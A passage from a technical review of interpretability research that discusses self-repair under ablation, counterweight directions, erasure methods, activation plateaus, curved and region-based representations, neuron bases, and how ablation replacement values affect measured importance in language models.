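Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on general text, whereas earlier work had studied whole layers on factual prompts. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial on average and very noisy from token to token. Sometimes removing a head that had been supporting the correct token raised that token's score.

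Some of this repair involves no spare copy. Before computing token scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the division enlarges everything that remains, including other evidence for the same token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

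They also traced repair to small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's effect. If a head adds x to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the pair contributes 0.3x. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x, not x. The ablation correctly measures what the model loses without the head, but undercounts what the head itself adds to the score.

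Rushing and Nanda also give a reason not to worry too much about self-repair. A researcher mapping a mechanism mostly needs to know which parts matter, and a part with a very large effect still stands out even when the model compensates for most of its removal. This argument is weaker for borderline parts, and it fails where repair is complete, which they think may happen on narrow sets of prompts.

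### A backup or a counterweight

The clearest case of near-complete repair comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it prefers "Mary" over "John". Researchers had already identified three attention heads that help write the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the gap between the two names' scores only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads then raise their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone.

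Gong and colleagues describe the eight heads as dormant backups that switch on when the main heads fail. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that reading. They argue that an ablation gives one data point, which is not enough to tell whether a part switches on or always responds in proportion to its input, so they varied the input by degrees.

Their models were four open ones from different developers, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the task was to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a series of values. At λ = 1 the neurons had their normal value, at λ = −1 the value they take when the statement is changed from true to false or the reverse, and at λ = 0 the midpoint. At each setting they measured how much other directions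 contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on would stay flat and then rise. What they found was close to a straight line:

contribution = c + γλ

Of 81 directions downstream of the core neurons, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight, because it always opposes the core signal and weakening the core reduces that opposition. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two settings in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. This shows that the response is smooth, though other smooth curves might have fitted too. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the change that Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's figure would suggest.

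The GPT-2 result is compatible with this account. The eight heads contributed 0.57 before any ablation, so they were not fully dormant, and their contribution grew steadily as Gong's team removed more of the main heads. When Ahmad and colleagues tested the same circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the line, all seven acting as counterweights. Outside GPT-2, though, their evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer.

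Under either explanation, ablation undercounts the directions that matter. In Llama 3 8B, the counterweight that Ahmad and colleagues highlight contributes −0.10 to a verdict with a total effect of 7.78. A researcher who ablated directions one by one in the undisturbed model would probably dismiss it as noise. Its contribution becomes positive, at 0.25, only when the core signal is disturbed strongly enough.

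Some compensation also happens all the time, even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, a layer tends to write a vector partly opposed to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the opposition weakened, and some early layers wrote a vector in the same direction as the missing one.

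They then asked which directions the next layer corrects. For a small change Δ in its input, a layer's output changes by about JΔ, where J is again a Jacobian, and the residual stream carries Δ + JΔ forward. Along many of the directions the previous layer had used most, JΔ was close to −Δ, so the two terms almost cancelled. If ablation removes a component cv, then Δ = −cv, and the next layer adds about cv, which roughly restores the component. An edit at a single layer along such a direction should therefore mostly disappear one layer later, whether it adds or removes a component. Along another group of directions, the next layer increased the change by about half.

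### Erasing a property again and again

If a model has several copies of a property, a researcher might try to remove directions until no copies are left. In 2020 Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a procedure for this called iterative null-space projection. They train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations, remove the direction the classifier relies on, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until the predictions are no better than chance.

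A classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues developed from the same procedure, checks this by running the model on the erased activations. They tested BERT, an older Google model with 768 entries in each activation. Erasing phrase boundaries took a few dozen directions and had almost no effect on BERT's word predictions, although classifiers had found the boundaries easily. Erasing grammatical relations between words took more than 700 directions and ruined the predictions. But removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage, so the result is little evidence that BERT uses those relations.

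These totals don't measure how many directions a property occupies. LEACE, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, is based on a proof that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess, by the usual training losses, exactly when all classes have the same average activation. For a property with two values, removing one direction is enough to make the averages equal.

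Suppose a property adds 1 to both entries of a two-entry activation, and the second entry is much noisier than the first. A classifier trained to detect the property will rely almost entirely on the first entry. After a researcher removes that direction, a new classifier can detect the property from the second entry, for a count of two directions. Removing the difference in means, which points along (1, 1), equalizes the average activations with and without the property in one step, so the same property counts as one direction under this method.

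Activations can also still carry information about a property when their averages with and without it are equal. Suppose activations with the property are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often, and those without it are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), equally often. Both averages are (0, 0), and a linear predictor trained on these activations learns nothing. But the product of the two entries is 1 with the property and −1 without it. Feed-forward layers are nonlinear, so a later one could compute something like this product and write the property back along a new direction. Ravfogel's team erased all linear traces of gender from a set of word vectors, and a small neural network could still recover it with 85% accuracy.

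### Small edits and thresholds

An ablation can also fail because it is too small. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel rotated an early activation in GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping its length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from artificial activations drawn at random instead, the predictions began to change at once.

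In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually replaced one prompt's activation with another's. For unrelated prompts, the model's final activation stayed almost constant, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. The jump became sharper with more training and in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

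Ablation also rotates the activation. Removing a component one tenth as long as the whole activation turns the activation by just under 6 degrees. A turn of 40 degrees would require removing a component 64% as long as the activation. By that standard, most ablations of one direction at one layer would stay on the plateau. But the 40-degree figure is for random directions in one small model, and a model may be more sensitive along the directions it uses.

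There is a theoretical reason to expect that. In superposition, every active feature also registers faintly along other features' directions. A model that computes with such features has to suppress these faint signals while still responding to real ones, so it should respond more readily to a pure feature direction than to a mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They computed 33 differences in means for properties such as gender, wealth and language, and measured how far they had to push an activation along each before later activations changed markedly. Then they pushed along mixtures of two. If s and t are the two parts of a push, each as a fraction of the push needed along that direction alone, they modelled the threshold as

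sᵖ + tᵖ = 1

With p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters. With a larger p, mixtures need a bigger push than pure directions. The average p was 2.42 for differences in means, and between 2.03 and 2.05 for random directions, differences between random pairs of activations, and the directions of greatest variance. For differences in means, p stayed above 2 in all six model families tested.

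The effect is modest, since at p = 2.42 an even mixture needs a push only about 6% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect a higher p for the model's true features, because in a toy model with known features, p fell towards 2 as they tilted the directions away from those features. They also note that plateaus could have causes other than error correction. Early attempts to find features by searching for directions with a high p turned up directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.

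Plateaus complicate steering as well. A small dose may do nothing because the activation has not yet crossed a threshold, so its failure is weak evidence about what a larger dose would do. Averaging over many prompts can hide these thresholds. In Jalal-Kamali's Llama experiment, the share of clarifying questions rose with every increase in the dose. For each prompt, though, the model either asked a question or didn't, and the share would rise smoothly if each prompt had its own threshold.

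In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) used such thresholds to choose the dose. They moved activations of Llama 3.1 8B along the direction from English to Chinese and measured how fast the output of later layers changed. It changed slowly within two regions, one for each language, and quickly at the border between them. A fixed dose can stop short of the Chinese region or overshoot it, so for each token they computed the dose that would move the activation to where the output changed most slowly.

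On 10,000 tokens of English web text, the model's top prediction was a Chinese character 58.6% of the time with an untuned fixed dose, 74.8% with the best fixed dose from a separate tuning set, and 77.9% with individual doses. Choosing the best dose for each token in hindsight gave 82.4%. For some tokens, mainly pieces of unfinished words, no dose switched the prediction to a Chinese character. Most of the gain came from a better fixed dose, so finding no effect in a steering experiment that tries only one dose is weak evidence that a direction does nothing.

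Models can also correct the effects of an activation edit while writing an answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) analyses 146 episodes in which Llama 3.3 70B went off topic, wrote a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right", and returned to the question. Someone who scored only the end of such an answer would conclude that the steering had failed.

### What survives removal at every layer

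Llama 3.3 70B still asked some clarifying questions after Jalal-Kamali removed the direction linked to them at all 80 layers. The unmodified model asked 44 across the two halves of the data. With the direction removed, it still asked 12 of those, along with two new ones. Removing a random direction barely changed how often the model asked.

The result counts against the strongest version of the undercounting view, since removing one direction stopped most of the behaviour. The 12 cases where the behaviour survived still need explaining. The direction came from layer 40, and removing it equalizes the average activations of the two kinds of prompt at that layer, at least for the prompts used to compute it. At layer 20 or 60, the difference between the averages may point in a different direction, in which case the ablation would leave most of it in place. The ablation also leaves any nonlinear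 trace of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. A simpler possibility is that 50 prompts gave an imprecise estimate of the right direction.

Jalal-Kamali also estimated the direction with a form of regression. The regression directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, yet each separated the held-out prompts about as well as the difference in means did. So the information can be read along directions that are far apart. But with 8,192 dimensions and 50 prompts, many directions will separate the groups, and the model may not use all of them. A more informative test would fit a new direction to the activations after the ablation, remove both directions, and see whether the 12 questions disappear.

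### Removing copies together

Defenders of ablation can reply that ablation misses spare copies only when it removes one part at a time. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part in any measurement of that part alone in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows.

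In GPT-2 small, when the researchers first removed the right heads, a known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. With ordinary single ablation, the figure was 60%, where chance is 50%. It fell to 40% when they first removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage.

After removing the three main heads, they also clamped the eight known backups, holding them at their values from the undisturbed run so they could not respond. This shrank the gap between the two names' scores by a further 0.57. Clamping the method's own top eight candidates reduced it by 0.90, and clamping eight random heads by 0.27, with a wide spread. The J-space experiments similarly used a clamp to stop the remainder from acting through the J-space.

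Joint ablation finds copies that clamping misses, as the example with two full copies shows. Suppose a researcher removes A and clamps B at its undisturbed value of 1. The output is still min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, because B did not need to change. Clamping exposes parts that respond to the damage, so it misses a copy that was already fully active. Removing A and B together exposes B in either case.

But the researcher needs to know which direction to remove first. If a classifier has already identified A, removing it and then testing the other candidates one by one will reveal B. If there is a third full copy, C, that second round also finds nothing, because removing either B or C leaves the other in place. Without a known first direction, the researcher has to try combinations, and their number grows quickly.

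The method is also less precise outside the circuit where Gong's team developed it. Across twelve further tests, the correlation between a head's rank and the repair it carried was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it picked did more than random heads to complete a known mechanism for continuing repeated text. In three of the eight, taking the next most obvious heads of the same type worked at least as well. All these tests concern attention heads, and GPT-2 small has only 144 of them. There is no comparable ready-made list of directions, so a joint ablation can only test the ones that someone has already thought to look for.

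## The view that fixed directions are the wrong unit

Some people doubt that a model has a fixed set of directions to find. Testing directions jointly makes sense only if it does, and both those who think ablation finds most of the directions and those who think it misses most of them assume that a complete list exists. To belong on such a list, a direction would have to play the same role at different strengths, in combination with other directions, and across prompts. If later layers respond in one way when an activation's component along a direction v is 2 and in another way when it is 6, then v has no single role, and removing it measures something different in each case.

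### One vector, four behaviours

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments that Hewitt of Columbia University published in November 2026. They test the two conditions for a linear representation, that intensity works as scaling and composition works as addition.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v and chose four strengths. Adding v at each strength steers the model towards a different task, one of which is to answer with negative sentiment. If a vector's length represented intensity, adding v at a greater strength should have made the answers more negative. In the second experiment, v₁ steers towards one task and v₂ towards another, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

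Hewitt worked with common language models and common steering goals, and found the vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector in small steps to reduce a loss. In general form, the loss for this kind of training is

loss = −log p(target reply) + λ · KL

The first term falls as the steered model becomes more likely to write the target reply. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. It is usually included to keep the steered model's predictions close to its normal ones, and λ sets the weight of this term.

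Ordinary feed-forward layers are capable of this behaviour. Suppose later neurons see only s, the strength along v, and together compute

b(s) = max(0, s − 1) − 2 · max(0, s − 2) + max(0, s − 3)

This is 0 up to s = 1, rises to 1 at s = 2, and is 0 again from s = 3 onwards. With three more such bumps at larger s, each writing a different vector, one direction controls four behaviours. The second result needs only three neurons, which could compute the following, where x and y are the strengths along v₁ and v₂.

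| Added to the activation | max(0, x − y) | max(0, y − x) | max(0, x + y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ablation gives confusing results in both toy models. If an activation extends 4 along v, removing v doesn't change b, because b(4) and b(0) are both 0. A researcher who tested only such prompts would conclude that v has no effect. If an activation contains both v₁ and v₂, removing v₂ stops the third behaviour and starts the first.

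### Whether trained vectors are natural

One objection is that gradient descent can reach any point in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the vectors it finds may work only because of quirks in the network that ordinary text never triggers. If so, they don't correspond to anything the model uses.

Hewitt sees no reason to call SAE vectors or differences in means more natural than steering vectors trained by gradient descent. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is an odd object too, and the gradient-trained vectors steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt asks anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples, but allows that such a definition may exist.

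The point about averages is fair, but better steering is weak evidence that a vector is natural, since the vectors are trained to steer. For ablation, a fairly simple criterion is whether activations on ordinary text ever extend along v by anything close to the four strengths. If they don't, ablating v removes almost nothing, and the four behaviours show how the network responds to input it doesn't normally receive. One could also measure Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's exponent p for trained vectors, since p was higher for differences in means than for random directions.

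Many researchers take successful steering as a sign that they have found the model's own direction for a concept. The experiments weaken that inference even on the sceptical reading, because by that standard Hewitt's vector would count as the model's own direction for four different concepts.

### Counting characters along a curve

Evidence from undisturbed activations avoids the objection about trained vectors. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width, and a model that predicts such text has to work out when to start a new line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped a collection of prose at maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks correctly at every width.

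The model therefore must track how many characters it has seen since the last break. The average layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve that partly resembles a helix, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance among them. Yet a linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own would look like strong evidence for a single "count" direction.

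The researchers explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use far too many of the stream's dimensions, and a single line would leave too little room to tell the counts apart. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts similar and still separates them from more distant ones.

The model uses these curves to estimate how many characters remain on the line. The line width has its own curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a particular offset, so that their dot product is large when the count is a certain distance short of the width. Several heads with different offsets together give a good estimate. The model holds this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. The final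 decision is therefore linear, even though the model represents the character count on a curve.

To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers zeroed the subspace at one early layer. This did much more damage than zeroing a random subspace of the same size, but only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count itself. On a prompt where the current line had 42 characters, they replaced the activation a with

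a − μ(42) + μ(c)

where μ(c) is the average activation at count c. Making this change only within the six dimensions was enough to alter where the model broke the line. They caution that zeroing a subspace can also delete other features that overlap with it. They thought the risk was acceptable here because the count is active almost everywhere in the text, so other features have less chance to share its space.

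### Removing one direction from a circle

Days of the week, which some models lay out in a circle, show what ablating a single direction does to a curved representation. Put the seven days at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and so on. Removing the horizontal direction leaves only the second entry:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
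|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

All seven values differ, so the activation still identifies the day exactly. Removing the vertical direction instead leaves Monday distinct but gives Tuesday the same value as Sunday, Wednesday the same value as Saturday, and Thursday the same value as Friday. About 70% of the information about the day, measured in bits, still remains.

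Although this ablation leaves all the information in place, it can still change the output, depending on how later layers read the circle. Suppose a later layer identifies the day by taking the dot product of the activation with each day's original vector and choosing the largest. After the horizontal ablation, Tuesday's activation is (0, 0.78), which scores 0.61 with Tuesday and 0.76 with Wednesday, so the layer picks Wednesday. It gets only Wednesday and Saturday right. A layer that read just the second entry would still get every day right, provided that noise didn't blur Tuesday and Wednesday, which are now only 0.19 apart instead of 0.87.

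Similarly, if a helix represents 150 character counts in three turns, removing its long axis leaves the position around the coil, which narrows the count to three candidates 50 characters apart.

Curvature also makes it unclear what to count. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same character count in several equivalent ways:

| Description of the character count | Number of parts |
|---|---|
| Position along a curve | 1 |
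| Dimensions of the subspace around the curve | 6 |
| Learned features, each active over a range of counts | 10 |
| Classifiers, one for each count | 150 |

None of these numbers is the true number of directions. But a researcher can still delete the count by removing six fixed directions that span the six-dimensional subspace. Curved representations rule out having one direction per concept, but a complete list of subspaces could still exist.

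Finding the right subspace can be difficult. The team first tried probes and patching without looking at learned features, and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained the probes on quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

### Regions with their own directions

A list of subspaces would fail if the useful directions changed from one part of activation space to another. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used an older statistical method, the mixture of factor analyzers, to describe activations in a way that allows for this. The method treats activations as a collection of clouds, each with its own centre and its own directions of spread:

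h = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are the directions in which activations in that region vary, z is the position along them, and ε is noise. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a new activation came from each region.

The researchers fitted up to 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions, to 100 million activations at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions are narrow, such as one around the token "National", where the local directions reflect how a text uses the word. Others cover a whole topic, such as films, and their local directions separate genres. A concept as broad as emotions spans several neighbouring regions.

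A global direction for "horror film" might therefore be the wrong thing to look for. On this description, the model places the activation in the film region and then moves it along a direction that separates genres there but may not do so elsewhere. Even within one region, the columns of Wₖ can be rotated among themselves without changing how well they fit the data, so the method identifies the subspace they span but not the individual columns.

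The description performed well when the researchers intervened on the models. On benchmarks for locating the part of an activation that carries a given variable, it beat a strong supervised method on 5 of 8 tasks. It also steered better than SAE features in most settings, typically with about double the score for coherence and match with the intended concept. To steer towards a region, the researchers moved the activation h part of the way to the region's centre μₖ, replacing h with (1 − α)h + αμₖ. There is no equally obvious way to ablate a region, because its centre is a location, and a researcher who wants to move an activation out of the film region has to decide where to put it instead.

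In one sense the method still produces a list of vectors. With 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions, it produces 352,000 vectors for Llama's residual stream, which has 4,096 entries. It adds a rule for which vectors apply to a given activation. The length of the list also depends on the settings chosen, and the method doesn't identify a correct number of regions. As the researchers allowed more regions, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad even at 32,000.

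### One concept in different contexts

When the shift that a change produces depends on context, the difference in means averages the shifts across contexts. Suppose making an email more formal shifts its activation by (2, 0), and making a text message more formal shifts it by (0, 2). With equally many of each, the difference in means is (1, 1). Steering an email by this average moves its activation only half as far as it should along the first axis and adds an error of the same size along the second.

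Ablating the average direction is similarly incomplete. It turns the email shift (2, 0) into (1, −1) and the text-message shift (0, 2) into (−1, 1). The two new shifts cancel, so the overall averages for formal and casual text are equal, as they would be after LEACE. Within each context, though, formal and casual text are still about 70% as far apart as before, and a later layer that represents whether the text is an email can still use that difference.

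Abdullaev and colleagues designed a steering method for this situation. They separately cluster activations with the concept and activations without it, then match clusters across the two groups so that activations move as little as possible. Each matched pair has its own shift. The method moves a new activation by a weighted average of these shifts, giving nearby clusters more weight. In experiments on reducing toxic text, it worked better than earlier methods without making the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

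They also found that the shifts for different clusters lie mostly in a space of few dimensions, and a version restricted to fewer directions worked about as well or better. This gives some support to the use of fixed lists. In the example with emails and text messages, removing both (1, 0) and (0, 1) deletes formality in both contexts. A small subspace may often cover all of a concept's local directions, but the researcher has to have sampled the relevant contexts to find it.

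Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, found a stronger dependence on context. They studied rewrites of multiple-choice questions that should leave the answer unchanged but sometimes make a model answer wrongly. For Qwen3-32B, they took the difference between the original question's and the rewrite's activations at the output of one attention layer and added it back while the model processed the rewrite. They repeated this with the answer options in four different orders.

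| Direction added | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| From the same question in the same order | 16 of 37 |
| From another question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 |
| Random | 0 of 148 |

Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so with the options in only one order, and none did so in all four orders. So a direction that mattered in one order would often have had no failure to repair in another.

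A simple formula still predicted the failures well, even for types of rewrite that weren't used to fit it. The formula used the model's original margin between the right answer and its closest rival, the size of the rewrite's change to the activation, and how much later layers amplified that change. So general rules can predict when a model fails even if the failures don't share a direction.

The comparison with other questions is slightly biased against fixed directions. A difference taken from a single question includes much that is specific to that question, which could obscure a shared component. Averaging the differences over many questions would be a better test. Hu and colleagues also calculated a new direction for each order of the options, so they didn't test whether a direction from one order works in another.

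### Going back to neurons

Several researchers propose using the units the network already has instead of choosing directions in activation space. A neuron in a feed-forward layer computes a number *a* from the residual stream and adds *aw* to the stream, where *w* is a fixed vector in the model's weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that context switches on and off. On this account, the model does write along fixed directions, and only *a* depends on context.

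Researchers had largely stopped using neurons as the unit of analysis because a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds the token "John".

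They then checked how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once, which one would expect if the model had packed unrelated features into it. This happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They interpreted the output vectors with the J-lens, so the test could miss anything neurons write along the private directions Nanda described.

The results on facts are less encouraging for ablation, because making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still make sense of them as a set. But a researcher who switched them off one at a time would undercount the neurons that matter, as happens with directions.

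Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give a more optimistic figure. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward "experts". When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts, the model's loss on text rose by only 2.9%. That percentage applies to each token separately, and the strongest neurons differ from one token to the next, so the model may still need nearly all of its neurons over a long text. A small rise in average loss can also hide the complete failure of a rarely used ability.

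This sparsity looks less impressive when models of different sizes are compared, because larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but still leave researchers more neurons to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons per token grew about twentyfold.

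There is also a theoretical case for using neurons. Linsefors (2026, *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) expects superposition in the residual stream, where space is limited, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, switching off a neuron is a cleaner edit than removing a direction from the stream. In practice, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAE features, and using them doesn't require training a second network.

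A list of neurons is finite and requires no guesswork, but it leaves out the outputs of attention heads. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many attention heads work together to build the curve for the character count, so a complete account of line breaking would need to include them.

### Common without being universal

Defenders of fixed directions can accept most of this and still argue that linear structure is common enough to be useful. For example, Jalal-Kamali's direction for clarifying questions worked on held-out prompts.

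*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines a more striking case, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small Qwen model and made it much better at mathematics, mainly by stopping it from repeating itself in loops. The paper shows that the edit amounts to pushing activations along one fixed direction. Much as with a neuron, the strength of the push depends on context, because it is a weighted sum of the current activation's entries. Training the weights in that sum improved the result further.

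Some behaviours also seem to be more linear than others, in a way that researchers can measure before steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when the activations with and without a behaviour are further apart, and is unreliable when the behaviour has no coherent direction.

Hewitt doesn't deny any of this. The experiments don't rule out that some directions are truly linear, and Hewitt objects to relying on linearity as a general fact when interpreting models or making them safe. The disagreement is therefore fairly small for steering, since a direction that works on most prompts is useful and a good evaluation will show where it fails.

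Whether directions change their role between prompts matters more for a claim that ablation has found everything, because averaging over prompts hides the prompts where this happens, and they may be few. A researcher could look for them by removing half of a component as well as all of it, by repeating the ablation within separate clusters of prompts, and by removing directions in pairs to see whether their effects add up. Ahmad and colleagues came close to the first test when they varied their core neurons by degrees, and they found nearly linear effects. But all their prompts asked whether something was true or false, and Hu's rewrites suggest that reordering the options on a multiple-choice question can change which direction matters.

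## Does the result depend on what replaces the removed component?

A researcher who removes an activation's component along a direction has to put some value in its place, because later layers still use the activation. If the model then does worse, it may have needed the lost information, or the new value may have disrupted the later layers. An ablation score combines both effects, but only the first is evidence of the direction's role.

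### Five replacement values

| Method | What replaces the component |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of prompts |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another prompt, picked at random |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its value on a matched prompt without the relevant information, such as the same sentence with other names |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the lowest loss |

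Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the optimal constant, which they define as

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output with the component set to a, and the loss L measures how far apart the two are. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in models, trains its constants the same way.

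Li and Janson call the two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is harm from the replacement value itself, which may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or may conflict with the rest of the activation in a way that never occurred in training.

Suppose a component's value c is 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, and the model outputs c², so its normal outputs are 1 and 9. The table gives the average squared difference from those outputs for the four methods whose replacement value doesn't depend on the prompt.

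| Replacement | New output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 41 |
| Mean, 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Resample, 1 or 3 | 1 or 9 | 32 |
| Optimal, √5 | 5 | 16 |

All four ablation methods delete all the information c carries about the prompt, so deletion accounts for at most 16 points of the zero-ablation score. The other 25 points come from spoofing.

The general proof applies to any replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt. The average loss of such a replacement is an average of the losses from constant replacements, and no constant has a lower loss than a*. Any excess over the optimal score is therefore spoofing. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because a matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, so its activations can still contain some of the information the ablation is meant to remove.

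Li and Janson scored every attention head and feed-forward block in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. For the median component, the optimal-ablation score was 11.1% of the zero-ablation score, 17.7% of the resample-ablation score and 33.0% of the mean-ablation score. By this measure, most of the effect measured by the older methods on this task was spoofing. The ranking of components also changed with the method. Its correlation with the counterfactual-ablation ranking was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation is only a rough standard, though, and Li and Janson argue that its scores also include some spoofing.

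The choice of replacement affects how many parts seem to matter. When Li and Janson kept 1,000 of the connections between the model's parts and ablated the rest, the best circuit they found with optimal constants had 62% lower loss than the best with means, and 88% lower than the best with resampled values. A disruptive replacement makes the ablated parts look necessary, so a researcher who uses one will overestimate how much of the model the task needs. This result favours the view that a few directions carry a function, at least for narrow tasks in a small model.

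Optimal constants also showed more clearly where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Li and Janson corrupted the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored the normal outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token. With random noise as the corruption, the best group of layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and a stretch of middle layers recovered 7.0% on average. With an optimal constant, the best group recovered 42.6% and the middle layers averaged 1.7%.

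### What a constant can hide

A component can matter even if it has a low score under optimal ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a component has the value 5 on every prompt and a later layer fails without that value, mean and optimal ablation both give the component a score of zero. It is still load-bearing by the definition used here, because corrupting it changes the output.

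Mean ablation can easily preserve a direction's content on a narrow task. If every test prompt asks for a capital city, a direction that represents "the answer is a city" will be nearly constant, so replacing it with its average will leave that content in place. Computing the average over more varied prompts reduces the problem. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation lowered performance from about 60 to about 50 for both heads linked to reasoning training and heads from the base model, so it hardly distinguished the two groups.

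In newer models, the choice between replacing a component with zero and replacing it with its mean often matters less than it did in GPT-2. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammar performance from the two methods in each of seven models. The correlation was 0.988 or more in five of them, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The two methods make almost the same edit in the five models because average activations there are close to zero. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the same five heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0.

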